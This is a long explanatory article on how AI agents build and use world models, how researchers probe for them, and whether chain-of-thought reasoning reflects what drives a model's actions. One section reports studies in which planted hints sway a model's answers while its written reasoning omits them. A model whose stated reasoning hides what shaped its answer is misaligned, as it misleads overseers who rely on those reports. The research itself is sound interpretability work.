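# Designing AI systems that act on internal models and self-reflection

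## What it means for an action to depend on an internal model

An AI system can map observations directly to actions using patterns fixed in training. It can also predict the result of each available action and choose based on those predictions, and some systems also examine their own reasoning before they act. The difference matters most when circumstances change, because a fixed pattern may keep producing actions that used to work.

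The idea of acting on predictions is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives there, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. His example was an engineer who designs a bridge in thought and knows that it will bear a train, without having to build and test a series of bridges. In Craik's account, the thinker translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events. The model has to work like the original in the respects that matter, but it need not look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the tide. Craik also granted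 that any model must break down somewhere, because it is different from the thing it imitates.

### A robot, two routes and a fallen tree

Suppose a delivery robot has learned two routes from its depot to a customer, one of 4 steps and one of 7. It loses one point for each step. It then receives a message that a fallen tree has closed the short route. Its next action depends on what it has stored.

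Every such robot has a *policy*, the rule, usually learned, that maps what it observes to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as a probability for each action, given the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far. Some robots also have a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will change, in particular after a given action. For the delivery robot, this could be a table with one line per road (from this junction, turning east leads to that one). A robot with a camera can avoid predicting every pixel by using a *latent state*, a compressed description of the situation that stands in for the raw images. A *rollout* is the sequence of future states that the model predicts for a sequence of actions, and *planning* means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several actions. Zhu notes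 that people also apply "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a *model-free* and a *model-based* way of choosing the route. A model-free robot keeps only a running estimate of the total reward to expect from each place onward. After every step it corrects that estimate by the standard rule, here in the notation of Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*:

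V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the place the robot has just left, s′ is the place it has reached, and r is the reward for the step. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards, though here it is 1, so there is no discount. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the value the robot now predicts, minus the value it predicted before. After enough trips this error shrinks to zero, and the robot's stored values at the depot are −4 for the short route and −7 for the long one.

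When the tree falls, the model-free robot still sets off down the short route, because −4 is still the better value. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that −4 is a sum, and the robot has kept no record of its parts. The robot therefore can't use news about one road to update the total. It must drive up to the tree, get a worse result than it expected, and repeat the experience until the lower values have propagated back to the depot.

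The model-based robot stores the individual transitions and adds up the costs when it has to choose. When it learns that a road has closed, it edits only that road's line in its table. No rollout along the short route then reaches the customer, so the robot takes the long route on its first trip after the news. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is categorical. A faster learning rate would not give the model-free robot the right first move. Planning takes more computing time, though, and the planner's choices are only as good as its table. Where nothing changes, the model-free robot's stored numbers work just as well and require almost no computation.

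An agent can also fall between these extremes. The *successor representation*, which Russek and colleagues study, stores how often the agent expects to visit each later place and multiplies those counts by the places' current rewards. Suppose the short route has turned to mud, so the robot now loses three points on each step. Once a robot with a successor representation learns this, it computes −12 for the short route and −7 for the long one, and switches at once. But if the tree falls instead, its visit counts still assume the closed road is open, so it sets off down the short route. Adapting to a change in rewards is therefore weaker evidence of planning than adapting to a change in which places lead to which.

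### The revaluation test

Psychologists use the same logic to find out what an animal has learned. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. In the *revaluation test*, experimenters change the value of the outcome and check whether the action changes too.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in some rats and to the other food in the rest. In a later test where pressing delivered no food, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others. Withholding food was essential because rats that got the now-disgusting food after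 each press could have learned from that experience not to press, and the test could not have distinguished this new learning from planning.

Extended training can remove the effect. Drummond and Niv describe rats that adjust their pressing after a short course of training (four daily sessions, say) but keep pressing regardless after a long one (fifteen). They also report an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, they kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. The same animal acted out of habit at the first step of the sequence and on its goal at the next, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular action depends on a model than whether an agent is "model-based".

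Animals also don't fit neatly into either category. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared rats, people and simulated agents in a maze whose barriers kept changing. Both species' paths most resembled those of agents with a successor representation, though people's paths also shared features with those of a tree-searching planner.

The same test can be applied to machines by changing one fact, allowing no relearning, and observing the first action. The test cannot show where the model is inside the system, which is what most of the arguments about neural networks concern.

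### Having a model, reading it and using it

People who dispute whether a network "has a world model" often conflate three claims: that the network contains a model, that an observer can read that model from the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes as it runs), and that the network uses the model when choosing an action.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer a precise version, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their illustration. Let w be the state of the real living room, α(w) the camera image of it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the image into activations. Let φ(w) be the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains the floor-plan model if some simple function g recovers that position from the activations:

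g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The definition requires g to be simple because a complicated enough g could work out the position by itself, and its success would not be evidence about the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues say that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function recovers the position from the raw image. In practice, g is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from activations. The definition therefore comes close to equating having a model with researchers being able to read it, but a probe may still fail only because they tried the wrong class of function.

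For an action to depend on an internal model, the system must also use the model. If a vacuum cleaner has an internal floor plan, the rest of its network has to get from that plan to the motor command. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, deliberately changing one component to see whether behaviour changes with it. Good performance alone does not show that a system has or uses a model. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but Li and colleagues see little point in calling that a model of the game. Proofs that capable agents must encode a world model do not settle whether the agents use it. Li and colleagues also leave out the effects of actions, so a vacuum cleaner with only their kind of floor plan can locate itself but cannot simulate a route.

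A small network trained on the turns of random taxi rides in Manhattan shows how easily the claims get mixed up. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested it with forced detours, replacing its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The network completed 99% of rides without detours, but only 51% with detours at three-quarters of the turns. A map reconstructed from its outputs looked little like Manhattan, and the natural conclusion was that the network had no coherent map.

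Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found a map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the encoded position to another intersection one move from the taxi's goal. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network's next turn was the one that reached the goal from the new position, compared with 0% with no edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network therefore had a readable map that steered the taxi, but it failed to track the taxi's position reliably. Late in a ride and far from the goal, the signal for the current intersection weakens and overlapping signals for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, which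 supports this explanation, though many failures remained.

A system can use an internal map without planning. Beckmann and colleagues identify two mechanisms, one that favours legal turns and a "compass" that favours turns toward the goal. Neither compares whole routes, so a robot that steered this way could drive toward the fallen tree if the customer lay in that direction.

A system can also contain a readable internal model and make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave openly available language models a long random walk over a grid, with each square marked by an arbitrary word. The models' activations came to match the layout of the grid. But the models reached only about 40% accuracy, even on a small grid, when they had to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples and apply it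 to a new word. Some of them passed 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The paper calls a representation *deployable* in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and *inert* if it does not.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar split in Gemma, a Google language model. Researchers could easily read a signal in the activations for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but pushing the activations along that signal did not reliably change the model's risk choices. This result is ambiguous, because the researchers may have pushed in the wrong place. *Use and usability* (2026) applies the same standard to brains, where a pattern of activity that never reaches the rest of the system plays no part in behaviour and may not count as a representation.

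### Reflection can influence an action without describing it, and the reverse

Craik's small-scale model included the organism's own possible actions as well as the world, and the delivery robot needs to model its own actions too. If its battery lasts six steps but its planner ignores the battery, the robot will take the 7-step route and stop one step short of the customer. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own abilities, states or reasoning. A system *reflects* when it examines its own reasoning, model or proposed action and can change it as a result. The robot reflects if it notices, before leaving, that its plan relies on last night's battery reading, and takes a new reading.

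Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, compare one aspect of reflection to Socrates' *daemon*, an inner sign that never proposed an action but could stop one. They distinguish reflection from deliberation. A machine can deliberate, for example by weighing two routes, without representing itself. When it reflects, it examines itself doing the weighing and the setting in which it does so.

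The most visible candidate for reflection in language models is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. A model can easily write a sentence like "I should check the battery first". Whether that sentence influences the action is a separate question from whether it accurately describes what caused the action.

A model's chain of thought can influence its answer without accurately reporting what shaped it. In *hint* experiments, researchers add a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. *Thought Branches* (2025) recounts that the hint shifts the model's answers even when the chain of thought never mentions it. The chain of thought may still influence the answer in such a case, because the hint can slightly bias one sentence after another, and the biased reasoning then leads to the answer.

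*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning text can change a model's action. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a grid of walls with a key and a locked door, then transplanted its reasoning from one decision into another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken.

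A system can also report accurately on itself without its actions depending on the report. Suppose the model-free robot printed a line after each departure, such as "took the short route because its stored value was −4 against −7." The line would be accurate, but removing the printer wouldn't change where the robot goes. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in three cases where their model walked into a wall. When asked in a separate query, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the reports were accurate about the wall but didn't explain why the model chose to walk into it. They do show that a system can contain correct information and still act against it.

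Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* when it reports what produces the action, and *performed* when it reads like deliberation but doesn't report this. Many definitions of faithfulness also require the text to influence the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness, which together cover both influence and accuracy. *RFEval* (2026) requires causal influence, plus consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy, because a model that followed a hint can write a consistent argument that leaves the hint out.

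The two properties also call for different experiments, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues about explanations that a model gives after answering. Researchers can test influence by editing the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes. To learn whether an explanation tracks the real cause, they have to control that cause themselves, for instance by planting a hint, then hold the answer fixed and check whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the hint.

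## Whether to build an explicit world model or let training produce one

A designer who wants the delivery robot to act on predictions can give it an *explicit* world model, a separate component, such as the table of roads, that people can query and edit. Or the designer can train one policy on many deliveries and hope it develops an *implicit* world model, meaning predictive information spread through the policy's weights. The Manhattan taxi network's map was implicit because nobody had put it there.

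Building an explicit model takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide what it should represent and gather data on the effects of a robot's actions. That work is hard to justify if capable policies can do without a model or form one during training anyway.

### Brooks and LeCun

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case against building an explicit world model in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, because a stored model goes out of date and leaves things out, whereas a robot that senses often enough can read the current situation directly. Brooks built his robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places, all without consulting a central map. In *General agents contain world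 models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that later model-free agents, which handle a wide range of tasks, largely support Brooks's view.

A robot of Brooks's kind would drive until it sensed the fallen tree, because its sensors detect only what is in range. This works if the robot can steer around the tree. But if the tree blocks the road three steps out, the robot drives three steps there, three back and seven along the long route, for a total of 13. A planner with advance information about the tree would need only 7. Brooks's advice therefore works best where a wrong move has only minor consequences and the robot can undo it.

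Yann LeCun takes the opposite side in *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University. He divides agents into plain policies and planners, and puts agents built on language models among the plain policies, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". As evidence, he says that AI can pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no robot can clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do without training.

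LeCun blames the training data as well as the design. He estimates that a language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours, two million nerve fibres, roughly a byte per second each). The comparison supports his point only weakly, because it counts raw bytes and much of what the eye sends repeats from one moment to the next. He also has a stake in the answer. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a startup that builds world models.

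His criticism combines a claim about design with a claim about ability. A plain language model does lack a separate component for predicting what an action will do, but it could still make such predictions if training has put that ability in its weights. Whether training must do so is a mathematical question, at least for idealised agents.

### What Richens and colleagues proved

An early attempt at an answer was the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970), whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues, who wanted a result about prediction, point out that the proof only establishes that a certain kind of optimal controller acts deterministically, so a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

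Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of all these probabilities, accurate to within some error. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent's policy is deterministic.

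A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to meet several such goals in order, and the *depth* n is the length of the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one:

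chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80% of the time. The bound has to hold for every goal up to depth n.

The proof is a recipe for extracting P from the agent's choices. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross an icy bridge, gets over with probability P, and afterwards always returns to the near side. An experimenter offers it a goal with two alternatives:

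- sound the horn, then attempt the bridge ten times and get over at most k times;
- flash the lights, then attempt the bridge ten times and get over more than k times.

The horn and the lights don't affect the ice. They only commit the robot to one alternative, so the experimenter can tell from its first action which one it treats as more likely, without watching it cross or looking inside it. The experimenter starts with k at 0 and raises it until the robot switches from the lights to the horn. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two crossings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a competent robot switches at k = 3, and the experimenter estimates P as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because at both k = 2 and k = 3 the worse alternative is more than 10% less likely to succeed than the better one.

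Each attempt adds two sub-goals (reach the bridge, get the required outcome) and the signal adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The number of attempts is (n − 1)/2. Without the factor (1 − δ), the right-hand side is the standard deviation of the success rate over that many attempts. A higher failure rate makes the switching point less informative and widens the bound.

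With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.24 at depth 11, which is little better than a guess. At depth 101 it is at most 0.075. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent would have to be this reliable on goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals. The relative error can be larger for rare events. For P = 0.01 at depth 101, the bound is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. This is a problem for using an extracted model to check an agent's safety, since many accidents are rare.

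By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals about only the very next state puts no bound on the probabilities. To choose between two bridges, the robot needs to have learned only which one is safer. It would make the same choice whether the chances of a safe crossing were 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%.

They also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents were model-based and answered each query by consulting a learned table. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but gives no evidence that model-free training produces a world model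 to extract.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A large enough lookup table from goals and histories to actions would satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could extract every probability from the table, even though the agent would never compare two predicted futures. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the conference version as *General agents need world models*. The later title uses "contain", which is closer to what they proved.

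The theorem also doesn't cover the fallen tree, because it assumes an agent that faces new goals in an environment that never changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already shown that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

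Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the horn and the lights would always do at least half as well as the best one, yet we could infer nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to master far fewer goals.

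Cifuentes's extension to agents that see only part of the state applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states. An agent can be optimal by making the right first move and then wandering at random, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails once the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. The conclusion therefore seems to depend heavily on the demanding goals.

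*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, and treats partial observability in terms of what the agent can observe. Its agents bet on whether an observation will follow a series of actions. Simple bets reveal little, because a robot that correctly bets that a road is open could put the chance at 60% or 90%. If the robot must instead choose between that bet and lotteries with known odds, the odds at which it switches reveal its estimate. For a robot that always chooses correctly, Nayebi guarantees a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.5 with one lottery, which is useless, and at most 0.05 with ten.

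Nayebi also points out that even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions, such as whether the robot that slid on the north bridge this morning would have got over the south bridge. The table gives the odds for each bridge but not whether the same frost affects both. Nayebi concludes more broadly that tests force an agent to have only the structure they probe.

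The depot looks the same to the robot before and after the news of the tree, but the right first move differs. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent that does well in both situations must store different information in each. Suppose the robot always passes through the depot, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and its loss is at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn there. Its memory states in the two situations must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A single bit for "tree" or "no tree" could meet this requirement. Recovering the road network from the robot's memory requires the further assumption that the memory also suffices to predict the values of special test goals.

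Being optimal for a more ordinary goal implies much less knowledge of the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward function carries n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while an unrestricted transition table of the same size has 1,900 independent probabilities. The team's informal explainer, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, says this is a long way from showing that the information has the structure of a world model.

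Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and take this as a reason to build explicit models. Their theorem can also support leaving the explicit model out and training for generality, if any sufficiently general policy must contain the same information. The better choice depends on whether ordinary training produces models that networks use.

### Models that training has produced

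The best-known early evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. The team then flipped a disc in the encoded board and compared the model's predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit, which shows that the model used its internal board to predict moves.

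Those probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear ones had done badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white. The model instead encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes work well with those categories. Looking for the wrong categories is a standing risk with implicit models.

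Training data strongly affect whether a network learns a coherent world model. The taxi study, by Vafa and colleagues, proposed two tests of coherence: whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and whether it treats them differently when they lead to different states. By these tests, an Othello model trained on synthetic games did well, and one trained on championship games did poorly. Likewise, the taxi network trained on random rides was far more robust than the one trained on shortest routes. The shortest-route network completed about 99% of rides when there were no detours, but only about two-thirds when detours came up at one turn in a hundred. Expert games and efficient routes visit few unusual positions, so training on them does little to make a network learn what happens there, which fits Nayebi's conclusion.

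A board or a map represents only the current state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has no built-in model or planner. It has three layers and runs each one three times before every move.

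Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the 8 × 8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes recovered routes before the agent had taken them. When the researchers held the agent still at the start of a level, the routes in its activations became more accurate with each pass, so the network was revising its plan while it waited. Writing a different route into the activations could also make the agent follow that route.

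*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, partly explains the mechanism. It reports that a similar network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory and extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. The connections that extend the paths encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a learned transition model.

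So training alone can produce a model that an agent plans with. But the Sokoban network practised on a great many levels, all with the same rules. The taxi network learned a usable map but no way of comparing routes. A designer who relies on training can't tell in advance whether a network will learn to plan with its model. Finding out afterwards took specialists with full access to the weights, and the networks they studied were small.

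### Whether reasoning needs a world model

LeCun's slides also deny that agents which map states to actions reason at all. The mathematics of 2026 is hard to square with that, if it applies to language-model systems as a whole. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. (A mathematician disputes who should have the credit for the method.) In December an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) recounts in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

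In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring how a model reached an answer from the fact that the answer is correct, because the model may have memorised it or matched a familiar pattern. A model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem from published work, so memorisation is a much less plausible explanation here than for exam questions. The proofs are good evidence of what Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning, a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results so far. They argue that one pass through a language model can't carry out an open-ended search because its depth is fixed, but that a model can get around this by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back.

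Their definition helps locate the disagreement about world models, because a search needs some way to get from the current state to the next one. In mathematics, the system can take the step itself by writing the next line of a proof. A proof checker can accept or reject the line, and a bad one wastes only computing time. Brooks's advice works best in this setting because the written proof is the world, and the system can inspect and revise it at will. A robot carrying plates can't undo a step, so it needs some way to predict the outcome first.

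LeCun seems to accept part of this. He grants that predicting the next symbol "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences", and objects to it only for continuous, noisy data such as video. On that view, success in a closed domain like mathematics isn't evidence against his position, because exact rules determine the consequences of each step.

Closed domains can still involve a world model. Othello is a closed domain, and a network trained only on its moves formed an internal representation of the board and used it. A system that searches for a long proof can't try every line of argument, so it presumably has some learned sense of where an approach will lead. Nobody has shown whether that sense is a predictive model or a good set of habits for choosing steps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can't settle the question, because it requires a finite environment and success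 across a whole family of goals. Mathematics isn't finite, and one proof doesn't show that kind of general success. The proofs do show that a system can reason at length about something new without a separately built world model, but they neither support nor weaken LeCun's claim about the dinner table.

### When to build the model

The case for an explicit model is strongest where mistakes are serious or permanent and someone can report changes in the environment. An operator can delete one road from a table and know which plans will change, but there is no comparably reliable way to delete a road from a policy's weights. An explicit model also lets people inspect a prediction before the system acts on it. These advantages depend on the model being accurate enough over the length of the plan.

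A plain policy is the better choice when goals are immediate, when tasks stay the same, or when the system can try actions with little effort and undo them, as with proofs or code that has good tests. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from lookup tables, whose whole policy is fixed before use, to agents that model their environment and adapt. Many useful systems can stay near the lookup-table end. For designers who rely on an implicit model, the Othello and taxi results suggest training on varied and even inefficient behaviour, then testing with interventions and detours, because a system whose world model has gaps can still score well on ordinary tasks.

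The designer also doesn't have to model everything. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out a broad range of instructions given in language must contain at least *partial* world models, covering the states and actions that matter for those instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, searching with partial models involved fewer actions at each step and earned higher rewards than searching with full models.

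## How to learn a world model

The delivery robot can learn its table of roads by counting. It drives around, records where each action took it, and divides:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (times action a in place s led to s′) / (times the robot tried a in s)

An agent that has tried to cross an icy bridge 100 times and succeeded 30 times can estimate its chance of success as 0.3. Counting fails for a robot with a camera because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Such a robot needs a model that treats similar situations alike. Its designer has to collect experience, choose what the state should represent, train a predictor, and check the predictions over many steps.

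### Collecting experience

Experience here means a record of what the system observed, what it did and what it observed next. The recorded behaviour doesn't have to be good. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of both expert and exploratory behaviour for training, and requires only that they cover the environment's dynamics well enough. Recordings of only careful driving would leave out hard braking on ice, much as the shortest routes left out the unusual positions that the taxi network needed.

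Too many successes in the data can also bias a model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built Dreamer 4, a world model of the video game Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). When they adapted it to particular tasks, half of their clips showed a player completing one. They trained the policy on those clips but not the predictor, because the predictor would have become too optimistic.

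Video is plentiful, but few recordings include the actions taken. To test how much a model can learn from video without actions, Hafner and colleagues trained one on 2,541 hours of play but supplied the players' actions for only part of it. They scored the predicted video on a scale from 0% (a model trained with no actions) to 100% (a model trained with all of them). With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. It also responded fairly well to actions in two regions of the game for which its training data included video but no actions (76% and 80%). A model trained without any video of those regions predicted them poorly, so the video was necessary.

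### Latent models that reconstruct observations

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, trace today's learned world models to a 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) predicted the next list, and a small controller chose actions from them. The PlaNet and Dreamer models developed this design. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes its general form as four functions:

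- memory: h_t = H(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- encoder: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- latent dynamics: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)

Here x_t is the camera image, a_t the action and z_t the latent state. The memory h_t holds what the current image doesn't show, such as a fallen tree that is now behind the robot. The symbol ~ means the model draws the value at random from a distribution, which lets it represent a bridge crossing that could succeed or fail.

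The encoder works out the latent state after seeing the image, and the latent dynamics has to guess it beforehand. Training pulls the two together. Dreamer models also predict the reward r_t, and their loss is, apart from weights and minor terms,

L = Σ_t { −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) + KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ] }

The first term is large when the decoder can't rebuild the image, and the second when the model predicts the wrong reward. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the latent dynamics' prediction was from the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder assigns a probability of 1 to the robot having crossed the bridge. If the latent dynamics gave that outcome a probability of 0.3, the third term is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If they gave it 0.9, the term is about 0.1. After training, the model can produce a rollout without any images by feeding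 its own predictions ẑ back into the memory.

Reconstruction provides a lot of training signal because the model has to reproduce every pixel of every frame. It also lets people see what the model predicts. But reconstruction alone would favour a tree's leaves over a battery warning light, because the leaves fill far more pixels. The reward term partly corrects this if the robot loses points for a flat battery.

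Wang and colleagues credit the third version of Dreamer with stable training in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Dreamer 4 keeps the idea of reconstruction but replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which looks back over the last 9.6 seconds of video. Hafner and colleagues first train a 400-million-parameter compressor to rebuild frames, using the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a measure of perceptual difference. They then freeze it and train a 1.6-billion-parameter predictor to remove noise from compressed frames:

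z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

L = (0.9τ + 0.1) · ‖ f(z̃, τ, d, a) − z₁ ‖²

The clean frame is z₁, z₀ is pure noise, and τ sets the mixture, from all noise at 0 to no noise at 1. The predictor f also takes earlier frames and the actions a as input. The factor in front gives more weight to frames with less noise, because the network can learn more from them. This formula applies when d, the size of a denoising step, is at its smallest. For larger steps, a variant of the loss trains the network to match the result of two half-sized steps, so it can generate a frame in 4 passes instead of 64. The team adds the reward predictor later, when adapting the model to tasks.

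Many video models predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame. Hafner and colleagues found that this leaves faint errors that build up over a long video. When they measured the loss on the clean frame instead, a standard video error score fell from 326 to 151, and the weighting factor reduced it to 102. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the model is accurate enough to train policies with no further real experience, but it samples more slowly than earlier Dreamers.

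### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, drops the decoder. LeCun proposed it in 2022 so that a model could ignore details nobody can predict, such as the position of each leaf. The model encodes the current image, predicts the encoding of the next one, and compares that prediction with the actual encoding. In the notation of Maes and colleagues, with o_t for the image:

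z_t = enc(o_t),  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

L_pred = ‖ ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1} ‖²

The network now produces its own target, which causes a problem called *representational collapse*. If the encoder turns every image into the same vector c, and the predictor always outputs c, the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, even though c contains no information about the image. A model that reconstructs images can't reach zero loss this way, because its decoder can't rebuild different images from one constant vector.

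The simplest solution is to freeze the encoder so that training can't change it. DINO-WM, one of the models that Maes and colleagues use for comparison, uses a frozen encoder already trained on about 124 million images. Training then can't make the prediction target easier, but the predictor is limited to the information the encoder keeps.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, train the encoder but shield the target. They hide patches of a video and train a predictor P to fill in the missing representations:

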